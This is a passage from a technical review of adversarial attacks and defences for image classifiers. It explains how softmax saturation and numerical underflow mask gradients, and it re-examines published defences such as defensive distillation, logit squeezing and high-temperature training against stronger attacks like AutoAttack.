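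Underflow does not explain the small differences on the other networks. In the TRADES network, the gap between the two largest logits stayed below 10, too small to cause underflow. Yu and Xu attribute the difference to ordinary rounding errors, which grow in relative terms as an image nears the decision boundary. But when they ran PGD with plain cross-entropy on this network in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, robust accuracy barely changed. If rounding were the main cause, 64-bit arithmetic should have made the attack noticeably stronger.

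Both logit-difference losses did worse than plain cross-entropy on MMA, YOPO and fast adversarial training, and on all five MNIST networks in Yu's comparison. Yu and Xu suspect that this is because these losses use only two or three logits. To test this, they enlarged the logits of the TRADES network until the probabilities of all but a chosen number of classes underflowed. The attack grew stronger as more classes were included. This evidence is suggestive at best, because excluding more classes required larger logits, which also increased saturation.

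Finding the best $T$ at each step adds little. It improved on $T=1$ by at most 0.19 points on the 15 networks, and on two ImageNet networks it was slightly worse.

### How AutoAttack combines its attacks

No single loss is strongest on every network, which is a reason to use several. Croce and Hein also changed how PGD chooses its step size, because a fixed step often leaves the loss stuck at a mediocre value. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and adds momentum, so each update keeps part of the previous one. It checks the loss at set points, the first after 22% of the steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

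PGD with momentum and cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% over the networks in the loss comparison. Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.00% with cross-entropy and to 48.53% with DLR, so changing the loss mattered much more than changing the step size. A few heavily masked networks probably account for part of this average. The plain logit difference, at 49.46%, was nearly as good as DLR but failed more badly on some networks.

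The four attacks in AutoAttack run with these settings:

| Attack | Uses gradients | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | yes | one run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with DLR, aimed at chosen classes | yes | nine target classes, 100 steps each |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error | yes | nine target classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack, a random search | no | 5,000 queries |

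For a target class $t$, the DLR loss takes the form

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

The denominator averages the third and fourth logits to keep the loss from becoming constant. Cross-entropy remains in the set despite its known failure, which makes sense because it beats the untargeted logit losses on networks such as YOPO. Square Attack covers cases where gradients are useless for any loss.

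### When a higher loss is not an error

Cross-entropy also has a flaw as an attack loss that has nothing to do with saturation. It measures how improbable the correct class has become, whereas an attacker needs some other class to overtake it. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, illustrate the difference with two sets of output probabilities for $K$ classes, of which the first is correct:

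$$p_A=\Big(\tfrac1K+\epsilon,\;\tfrac1K-\epsilon,\;\tfrac1K,\dots,\tfrac1K\Big),\qquad p_B=(0.5-\epsilon,\;0.5+\epsilon,\;0,\dots,0)$$

In this example $\epsilon$ is a small number, not the perturbation budget. With ten classes and $\epsilon=0.01$, the results are as follows.

| Output | Probability of correct class | Largest wrong probability | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
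| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | −0.10 | correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.04 | wrong |

If both outputs were reachable, an attack that maximised cross-entropy would end at A and miss the adversarial example. The logit difference ranks the two outputs correctly.

This can happen only when the cross-entropy is between $\log 2\approx0.69$ and $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. A misclassified input has a loss of at least $\log 2$, because its correct class has a probability of at most 0.5. If the loss exceeds $\log K$, the correct class has a probability below $1/K$, so another class must have a higher probability. Between these limits, the prediction can be right or wrong. The upper limit is 2.30 with ten classes and 6.9 with 1,000. With two classes, the range disappears. Robey and colleagues state that the loss can be arbitrarily large without an error, but this is true only if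 the number of classes can grow too.

In this range the softmax is far from saturated and the gradient is strong, so higher numerical precision would not help. The flaw is therefore a plausible reason why cross-entropy overstates the robustness of networks such as TRADES by a few points. If the correct class leads its two nearest rivals by only 0.1 and 0.3, plain cross-entropy weights the nearer rival only 1.2 times as heavily as the other, which splits the attack between them. Rescaling the logits so that the smaller gap is 1 raises this ratio to 7.4 and concentrates the attack on the nearer rival. Yu and Xu observed that, on images where only the rescaled loss succeeded, plain cross-entropy quickly brought the margin close to zero but never pushed it below zero. This observation fits the explanation here at least as well as theirs, but they did not test the two against each other.

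Robey and colleagues propose an attack, BETA, that avoids the problem by maximising $z_j-z_y$ within the budget separately for each wrong class $j$ and keeping the best result. If each maximisation were perfect, the attack would find an adversarial example whenever one existed. In practice, they ran 30 steps per class with a standard optimiser on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks and measured robust accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's.

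The choice of loss also matters when the attack is part of adversarial training. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 against ten-step PGD, and its robust accuracy under Auto-PGD fell from 44.36% at the best point in training to 42.62% at the end. When they trained with BETA, a better-directed attack, the figures were 44.32% and 44.12%. BETA prevented most of the late decline but did not raise the peak, so these results do not suggest that cross-entropy attacks during training limit the robustness a network can reach.

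### Targeted attacks slow down after they succeed

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack aims at a particular class $t$, and with cross-entropy it maximises $-\mathrm{CE}(z,t)$. Its gradient is

$$-\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}(z,t)=\sum_{i\neq t}p_i\,\nabla_x(z_t-z_i)$$

Saturation on the correct answer does not stop a targeted attack at the start, even with plain cross-entropy, because $p_y$ is close to 1 and the gradient is almost exactly $\nabla_x(z_t-z_y)$. In the 2 × 2 classifier with logits multiplied by 100, an attack aimed at dog has the gradient (−200, 300, −200, 100), the same as with the logit-difference loss. However, the attack needs one run per wrong class, which means nine runs for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet.

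The slowdown comes later, once the target takes the lead, because the weights in the sum add up to $1-p_t$ and the gradient shrinks with them. In the example, a single step with a budget of 0.3 puts dog's logit 40 above cat's. Cat's probability is then about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and dog's own term rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

This doesn't affect robust accuracy, because the image already counts as misclassified. But it matters to an attacker who wants the wrong class to lead by a wide margin, for example so that the altered image also fools another network. Such an attacker can work on the logits directly, as Ozbulak and colleagues did when they raised the "radio" logit into the thousands. Yu also derived a rescaling for targeted attacks, with separate rules before and after the attack succeeds, but tested the new loss only in untargeted attacks.

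### Checks that reveal gradient masking

Evaluators can often detect a failed attack without knowing a network's true robustness, because some results would be impossible or implausible if the attack worked. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published an influential list of such signs, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, and attacks that sometimes fail even with no limit on how much they can change the input.

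| Check | Result if the attack works | Case in which it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the change | accuracy falls to zero | ResNet-20 on ballots: still 100% |
| Raise the budget | accuracy never rises | the other ResNet-20: 16.8% at 4/255, 64.7% at 32/255 |
| Count zero gradients | few or none | ResNet-20: all 1,000 ballot images |
| Divide the logits by a constant | accuracy stays about the same | Atzmon network: accuracy drops sharply |
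| Change the attack loss | accuracy stays about the same | Atzmon network: from 79% to 40% |
| Take more steps | accuracy levels off | ordinary CIFAR-10 network: 57% after 5 steps, 16% after 500 |
| Compare with a black-box attack | the white-box attack is stronger | same network: 26% under black-box attack, 57% under 5 white-box steps |

*Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) reports the last two cases. The ordinary network had no defence, and its 57% accuracy reflects an attack that stopped too early. A stronger version of PGD reduced its accuracy to 4% after 500 steps. These two checks and the two that vary the budget expose a weak attack whatever the cause. Counting zeros and dividing the logits are more specific to saturation. Dividing the logits gives especially clear evidence for a single network, because any change in robust accuracy must come from the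 attack.

Removing the softmax is harder for an ensemble that averages its networks' probabilities. Grefenstette and colleagues had trained such an ensemble of four networks and worried that each network's softmax could hide its gradient. They therefore built a second version that averages the logits, and doubled the number of attack steps until accuracy stopped falling, at about 100 steps. Robust accuracy was 48.7%, against 49.7% for the original, so saturation was probably hiding little of the original's vulnerability. The comparison is less exact than rescaling a single network's logits, because averaging logits changes some predictions, and here it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.6% to 86.4%.

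A network can also pass the checks for saturation and still have masked gradients. Rescaling the logits barely changes the MMA network's accuracy under PGD, which is 47.69% with plain cross-entropy and 47.05% with the best $T$. AutoAttack reduces it to 39.76%, so something other than the scale of the logits keeps PGD from finding the additional adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds.

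## Defences that change the scale of the logits

Some defences enlarge the logits, and others shrink or bound them. Many looked strong in their original tests, which usually used attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy. Scaling a trained network's logits does not move its decision boundaries, but these defences also retrain the network, which can move them.

### Defensive distillation

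Distillation usually compresses a network by training a small network on the output probabilities of a large one. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, turned distillation into a defence with two networks of the same size. The first network learns from the ordinary labels with its softmax at a high temperature $T$. The second network, also at temperature $T$, learns from soft labels, which are the first network's output probabilities at that temperature. The second network then classifies new inputs at a temperature of 1.

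A network trained at a high temperature $T$ compensates by learning larger logits, about 100 times larger at $T=100$, so the softmax saturates when the temperature returns to 1 at test time. Papernot and colleagues expected the training to make the network less sensitive to its input. Raising $T$ shrinks the derivatives of the softmax output with respect to the pixels if the logits stay fixed, and they assumed that the weights would preserve this effect at test time.

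The first tests used a targeted attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, at most 112. For each network, Papernot and colleagues took 100 images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine other classes.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| no distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
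| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points, but it shrank the gradients almost to zero. At $T=100$, their mean size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. The computations used 32-bit numbers, in which values this small lose precision or round to zero. Papernot and colleagues interpreted the small gradients as a sign of a smoother network.

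Within a year, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They measured the average sum of the logits' absolute values, which was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T=100$. They then divided the logits by 100 before the softmax and slightly changed how the attack chose its pixels. The modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and needed 45 pixels, though they noted that they had tuned it for distilled networks.

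*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* attacked the logits of distilled networks directly and succeeded on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper cites *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) for the finding that the fast gradient sign method still failed on these networks after the attacker had divided the logits by $T$, but could not explain it. A single long step may overshoot on these networks, since attacks that take many steps succeed.

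Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found that a simple attack can defeat defensive distillation. They trained a network to tell two MNIST digits apart, using distillation at $T=30$, which made the logits roughly 15 times larger. The untargeted fast gradient sign method failed on most images, but the targeted version succeeded. They explained that saturation removes the gradient only for the untargeted attack.

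With only two classes, comparing the untargeted and targeted attacks isolates the effect of rounding. If $o$ is the wrong class, the untargeted attack follows $p_o\nabla_x(z_o-z_y)$ and the targeted attack follows $p_y\nabla_x(z_o-z_y)$. These gradients point in the same direction, so in exact arithmetic the two sign attacks would produce the same image. The distilled network resisted the untargeted attack only because $p_o$ was too small for the computer to handle accurately.

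A network can have strong gradients and still be robust if its boundaries are farther from the inputs than the perturbation budget. Adversarial training moves the boundaries outwards while leaving the network trainable. Katzir and Elovici's broader conclusion, that blocking targeted attacks would require destroying the gradients a network needs to learn, therefore doesn't follow.

### Saturated networks

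Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took their idea from neurons, whose branches often behave like switches that are fully on or fully off. They added a penalty that pushes every unit towards the flat parts of its activation function:

$$\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_i \phi_c(h_i^l)$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the input to unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $\phi_c$ measures how far this input is from a flat region. For a ReLU unit, $\phi_c(h) = \max(0,h)$, since ReLU is flat below zero. The penalty worked best when it also covered the logits. The table shows accuracy on MNIST under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25.

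| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, sigmoid units | 0% | 81.71% | 94.43% |
| Three layers, ReLU units | 0.41% | 91.04% | 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 5.62% | 83.83% | 98.45% |

The penalised networks outperformed adversarially trained networks without training on adversarial examples themselves. Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained their own versions of the two three-layer networks and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the others were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so the attack returned the original image.

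Making the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient repaired the attack. The unmodified network classified 1.7% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 96.6% under the original attack. In the ReLU network, the softmax was saturated, and scaling down the logits reduced accuracy under attack from 98.0% to 8.4%.

Making hidden sigmoids less steep can move decision boundaries, unlike dividing the logits, so the images had to be tested on the original network. Brendel and Bethge didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code and could not rule out differences between the two sets of networks. They also didn't repeat the iterative attacks that Nayebi and Ganguli reported their networks resisted. Their result therefore removes the evidence from the fast gradient sign method but doesn't show how Nayebi and Ganguli's networks would fare under a repaired iterative attack.

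### Logit pairing, logit squeezing and label smoothing

Penalties on the logits work in the opposite direction. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to the training loss that pulls the logits of two images together:

$$\lambda\,\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert^2$$

In adversarial logit pairing, $x'$ is an adversarial version of $x$, so the network learns to give both similar logits. In clean logit pairing, $x$ and $x'$ are two random training images, usually of different classes. Kannan and colleagues included this version only as a control and were surprised that it seemed to work. They suspected that it kept the logits small, so they also tried penalising the size of the logits directly, a method they called logit squeezing.

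In Kannan and colleagues' main result, adversarial logit pairing reached a robust accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. The attacks were targeted, with at most ten steps and a budget of 16/255. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports that Engstrom and colleagues soon reduced the accuracy of one ImageNet model trained with adversarial pairing to 0.6%. That model had learned from clean examples only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training.

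Mosbach and colleagues trained networks with all three methods and attacked them with PGD, first at its usual settings and then with more steps, larger steps and many random starting points (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10). The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST, usual PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, usual PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
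| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial examples | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial examples, with pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Only adversarial examples | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
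| Only adversarial examples, with pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing added almost no real robustness. Underflow probably doesn't explain their early success, because penalizing large logits works against saturation. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found a distorted surface with many local maxima where PGD gets stuck. For some images, PGD found an adversarial example only from a lucky starting point. Dividing the logits would not fix this problem.

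Mosbach and colleagues also attacked the squeezed MNIST network with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from loss values at random nearby points instead of computing it exactly. SPSA did not reveal the weakness either. It left the network with 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with many restarts reduced accuracy to 5.0%.

Label smoothing is closely related to squeezing. With a share $s$ of the target probability spread over all classes, the loss becomes

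$$\mathrm{CE}+s\,(z_y-\bar z)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the logits. Label smoothing therefore adds a penalty on the correct class's lead over the average logit. For the cat image, with logits of 3, 1 and −1 and $s=0.1$, the penalty is 0.2. It grows in proportion to the scale of the logits, while a squared penalty such as the one in logit pairing grows with the square of the scale.

According to *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), by Kanai and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues proposed a defence in 2019 that combines random input noise with either label smoothing or logit squeezing. Mosbach and colleagues did not test label smoothing. Label smoothing keeps the optimal logit margin far below the underflow threshold, but squeezed networks probably avoided underflow too, and PGD still overestimated their robustness. High accuracy under the usual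 PGD settings is therefore also weak evidence that label smoothing works.

### Bounded logits and steep output activations

Instead of penalising large logits, a designer can make them impossible. Kanai and colleagues place a bounded function just before the softmax. The hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number $u$ to a value between −1 and 1, shows what this does. With ten classes, the correct class's probability can't exceed

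$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+9e^{-1}}\approx0.45$$

and the cross-entropy gradient on its logit is always at least 0.55 in size. The softmax can't saturate. But cross-entropy still rewards a larger margin, and the margin reaches its limit of 2 only as the values of $u$ go to plus or minus infinity. Training can therefore keep enlarging these values, and the derivative of the hyperbolic tangent, $1-\tanh^2u$, then shrinks towards zero. The saturation has moved back by one step.

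Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, did this deliberately. They applied a sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent to the logits and trained with a high temperature inside that function, so that it computed $\tanh(u/T)$. At test time they removed the temperature, as in defensive distillation. They wanted to eliminate the gradient for targeted attacks too, which distillation leaves intact. On CIFAR-10, with $T=50$ and a budget of 6/255 or its approximate Euclidean equivalent, the attacks had these success rates:

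| Attack | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Sigmoid | Hyperbolic tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient sign steps, untargeted | 96.75% | 15.11% | 3.07% | 1.14% |
| Repeated gradient sign steps, targeted | 68.16% | 73.07% | 0.6% | 0.29% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 3.08% | 1.75% |
| DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest boundary | 99.98% | 100% | 2.17% | 0.89% |

The distilled network again resisted only the untargeted gradient steps. The new networks resisted all the attacks, but their accuracy on unaltered images was 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points lower.

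However, all four attacks need a gradient that passes through the steep activation. This includes the Carlini–Wagner attack, which avoids only the softmax that comes after the activation. In 32-bit arithmetic, $\tanh u$ rounds to exactly ±1 once $|u|$ exceeds about 9, and its computed derivative is then zero. With $T=50$, an input of $u/T = 0.18$ during training becomes $u = 9$ at test time, which is enough to cause this.

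Removing the temperature cannot have made these networks more robust. Both $\tanh(u/50)$ and $\tanh u$ increase with $u$, so the network predicts the class with the largest $u$ either way, apart from ties that rounding creates. An attacker who knows the network can restore the temperature or use the values of $u$ as logits. Tuna and colleagues tried neither, and they ran no attack that works without gradients. They describe the method as masking the gradients, so the low attack success rates are little evidence of where the decision boundaries are.

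### Training at a high temperature

In 2025, Xuan and colleagues reported that networks trained at a high temperature were slightly more accurate and, to their surprise, resisted PGD almost completely. They trained with ordinary labels and ran both the network and the attacks at a temperature of 1. Their method is defensive distillation without the first network. Katzir and Elovici had already tried this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that it matched full distillation in accuracy and resistance to attacks.

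With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to 94.29%. Accuracy on unaltered images was 95.05%, so PGD had almost no effect at the higher temperature. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy rose only from 19.19% to 37.32%.

Xuan and colleagues explain the effect by the direction of the gradient. They argue that an untargeted attack on an ordinary network moves an image towards its "error-prone class", the wrong class with the highest probability. Training at a high temperature makes the image's features nearly equally distant from all the wrong classes, so the attack moves towards all of them at once and makes little progress. They measured these distances on the CIFAR-10 test images and found that they varied less between wrong classes as the temperature rose, until it became very high.

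They also mention that the gradient becomes small, but they don't consider that it might round to zero. They write that running the attack at a temperature of 1 ensures that its gradients "are not attenuated". It more likely attenuates them, because the enlarged logits then saturate the softmax.

We can check by arithmetic whether underflow would produce the observed jump if we assume that a network reaches a confidence of 0.99 at its training temperature $T$, whatever the value of $T$. This check is an inference, not a result from the paper. The assumption is roughly in line with the finding of Agarwala and colleagues that networks trained at different temperatures end up similarly confident on the training set. With nine equally likely wrong classes, the margin is then $\log(9\times99)\approx6.8$ after division by $T$, and $6.8\,T$ at test time. The gradient disappears in 32-bit arithmetic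 above a margin of 103, or 87 on some hardware.

| Training temperature | Estimated margin at test time | Expected gradient | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | usable | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 68 | usable | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 204 | zero | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 680 | zero | 94.29% | 37.32% |

The estimate correctly places the jump between 10 and 30. Any assumed confidence between about 0.77 and 0.998 gives the same prediction.

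Other results in the paper are also consistent with underflow. A pretrained vision transformer already had 89.07% accuracy under PGD at a temperature of 10. Underflow at that temperature requires a confidence of at least 0.998, which is plausible for a network that classifies 98% of test images correctly. At a temperature of 30, the ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD was 96% of its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, 87% on CIFAR-100 and 78% on Tiny-ImageNet. Networks are usually less confident on harder datasets, so fewer images would reach the confidence needed for underflow. At a temperature of 100, the shares rose to 99%, 95% and 89%.

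The error-prone class may still contribute, but a gradual evening-out of distances doesn't obviously explain why accuracy under PGD jumps from under 1% to 91%. Dividing the logits by the training temperature before running PGD could decide between the explanations, because it should restore the attack if underflow is responsible.

The paper concedes that the networks have no robustness against targeted attacks, although it gives no figures. It treats this as a separate weakness and argues that attacks such as DLR, which concentrate on one wrong class, shouldn't count as untargeted. But every image that a targeted attack pushes into a chosen wrong class is also an untargeted adversarial example. If targeted attacks succeed within the same perturbation budget, true robustness is low even if accuracy under PGD is high.

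The Carlini–Wagner figures don't show a real gain either. On the undefended network, this attack left 19.19% of images correctly classified, while PGD with the same budget left none. Adversarial examples therefore existed for all of those images, but the attack, as Xuan and colleagues ran it, missed them. It may miss more on a network with much larger logits, so the rise to 37.32% could come from the attack failing more often, from better decision boundaries, or from both.

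### A masking defence from 2026

The same contrast between attack losses appeared in March 2026. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue that a network can't have both very sharp boundaries and low sensitivity near them, by analogy with the uncertainty relation of quantum mechanics. Their defence, ConjMask, fine-tunes an ordinary network and changes nothing at test time. Whenever the network misclassifies a training image, or classifies it with a confidence below 0.2, ConjMask multiplies each pixel value by its input gradient and replaces the pixels that have the largest products with noise.

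They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The last column uses the logit-ratio loss, DLR.

| Network | Training | Unaltered images | PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| ResNet-18 | ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18 | ConjMask and logit penalty | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
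| ResNet-18 | TRADES (adversarial training) | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ConjMask | 83.91% | 69.10% | 68.28% | 0.20% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ConjMask and logit penalty | 81.18% | 48.48% | 21.89% | 28.36% |

An attacker can choose the loss, so the ResNet-18 trained with ConjMask has a true robustness of at most 1.28%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but they regard it as evidence that ConjMask affects only the gradient of the cross-entropy, and they deny that the network obscures its gradients at test time. In the sense used here, however, a network has masked gradients if it resists attacks that use one loss but fails against attacks that use another, even if nobody added a masking device.

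Their remedy adds a penalty on the variance of the logits,

$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K(z_j-\bar z)^2$$

along with a term that compares the network's output on the masked image with its output on a uniform image of the same average brightness. For the cat image, the variance is 2.67, and multiplying the logits by 100 makes it 10,000 times larger. The penalty should therefore counteract saturation. In line with this, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy became much more effective on the ResNet-18, cutting accuracy to 36.92% instead of 77.02%. Zhang and colleagues didn't report the size of the logits, so saturation remains a guess.

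Saturation can't explain why accuracy under DLR rose from 1.28% to 43.29%, since that loss ignores the scale of the logits. Either the boundaries moved or the penalty hindered the attack in another way. The gap between the two cross-entropy attacks suggests the second explanation. Accuracy was 62.71% under plain PGD and 36.92% under Auto-PGD, although the attacks differ mainly in how they choose their steps. For the TRADES network, the gap is only 0.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues saw the same dependence on attack settings when they penalised the logits, and attacks with many restarts removed nearly all of the apparent robustness. Zhang and colleagues did not run the full AutoAttack, and they present their methods as tests of their theory, not as finished defences.

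### Whether any boundaries moved

The distance to the nearest adversarial example that an attack finds gives some indication of how robust defensive distillation makes a network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports average distances for attacks aimed at a random class. All of these attacks succeeded.

| Measure of distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
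|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to a pixel value | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The paper concludes that distillation adds almost no robustness. This is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 two of the measured distances to adversarial examples grew by about 80%. Even so, a largest pixel change of 0.023 is about 6/255, which is within the usual budget of 8/255.

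The increase may have occurred because the boundaries moved when the second network learned from soft labels, or because the attack is less efficient when the logits are 100 times larger. The temperature itself is probably not the cause, since its correlation with the Euclidean distance was only −0.05 when Carlini and Wagner varied it from 1 to 100 on MNIST. They didn't repeat this test on CIFAR-10.

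The evidence for adversarial logit pairing is better. Under the strongest PGD attack on CIFAR-10, it gave 10.7% accuracy, against 7.3% for training in which half the examples were adversarial. With 1,000 test images, this difference is probably not chance, but the difference on MNIST, 88.9% against 88.2%, could easily be. When all the training examples were adversarial, adding the pairing term did not help on either dataset. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the improvement was true robustness or another distortion of the loss surface. If it was true robustness, the adversarial images in the pairs probably matter more than the scale of the logits, because clean pairing, which lacks them, achieved almost nothing.

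Changes to the logits may also help as an addition to adversarial training. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* reports that penalties on the logits can make adversarially trained networks more robust, and it tested them with two gradient-free attacks as well as a gradient-based one. Xuan and colleagues tried a version with temperature, using the loss

$$\mathrm{CE}(z(x)/T,\,y)+\mathrm{CE}(z(x_{\text{adv}}),\,y)$$

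On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at $T=1$ to 49.16% at $T=70$, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. Underflow is less likely to explain this gain, because the second term uses logits that are not divided by $T$ and heavily penalises confident errors on adversarial images. But setting $T=70$ also divides the first term's gradient by 70, so training concentrates more on the adversarial images. Lowering the weight of the first term without changing its temperature would show whether the scale of the logits contributes to the gain.

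## Replacing the softmax or the cross-entropy loss

If the softmax or the cross-entropy were a main cause of fragility, a network trained without them should do better under strong attacks. Several groups have trained such networks, but a new loss can both move the decision boundaries and make an attack designed for cross-entropy fail. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it.

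### Squared error

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, gave each of the $K$ classes a target vector $v_k$ of length 1 and spread these vectors as far apart as possible, so that the inner product of any two is $-1/(K-1)$. The network learns to minimise

$$\lVert f(x)-v_y\rVert^2$$

where $f(x)$ is its output, and it predicts the class whose target is closest in direction. The gradient on the output is $2(f(x)-v_y)$. It also vanishes on a perfectly fitted example, but only in proportion to the remaining distance, and the optimum is finite. Training therefore has no reason to keep enlarging the outputs.

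Hu and colleagues proved a margin guarantee for very wide two-layer ReLU networks whose weights hardly move during training. If the two classes are a positive distance apart, then with high probability the decision boundary stays at least a fixed Euclidean distance from all the data, however many examples there are. The theorem doesn't give the size of this distance or show that cross-entropy would do worse. The guarantee is also weaker for attacks under the maximum norm, because a perturbation of Euclidean length r can change each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by only about r/55.

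They then trained ordinary image classifiers with both losses and ran 100 steps of PGD as well as AutoAttack.

| Data and network | Loss | Unaltered images | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | cross-entropy | 95.15% | 8.81% | 2.74% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | squared error | 95.04% | 30.53% | 4.10% | 0.86% | 0% |
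| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | cross-entropy | 93.94% | 1.04% | 0.33% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | squared error | 95.02% | 37.47% | 5.37% | 7.88% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | cross-entropy | 79.82% | 2.31% | 0.99% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | squared error | 78.91% | 13.76% | 3.67% | 1.21% | 0% |

Squared error looks far more robust than cross-entropy under PGD, but under AutoAttack most of that advantage disappears at 2/255 and all of it at 8/255. The one to five points that remain at 2/255 exceed the variation between runs, so squared error probably moves the decision boundaries outwards a little.

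The outputs of these networks are too small to saturate the softmax, so saturation can't explain why PGD overstates their robustness. The PGD figures come from attacks on the cross-entropy. With ten classes, an output exactly on its target scores 1 for the correct class and −0.11 for each of the others. If the attack applies the softmax to these scores, the correct class gets a probability of 0.25 and each wrong class 0.08. The gradient is strong, but it pushes towards all nine wrong classes almost equally, so the loss can rise without any of them scoring higher than the correct class. AutoAttack's targeted attacks avoid this problem. Croce and Hein also point out that attacks with similar overall success often succeed on different images, so robust accuracy is lower against the combined attacks than against any single one.

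Maximizing the squared error doesn't help the attack. Doubling an output that lies on its target raises the loss from 0 to 1 without changing the prediction, whereas the loss at the boundary with another class, halfway between the two targets, is only 0.56. Hu and colleagues therefore also tried an attack on the angle between the output and its target, but it rarely beat PGD with cross-entropy.

### Fixed class centres

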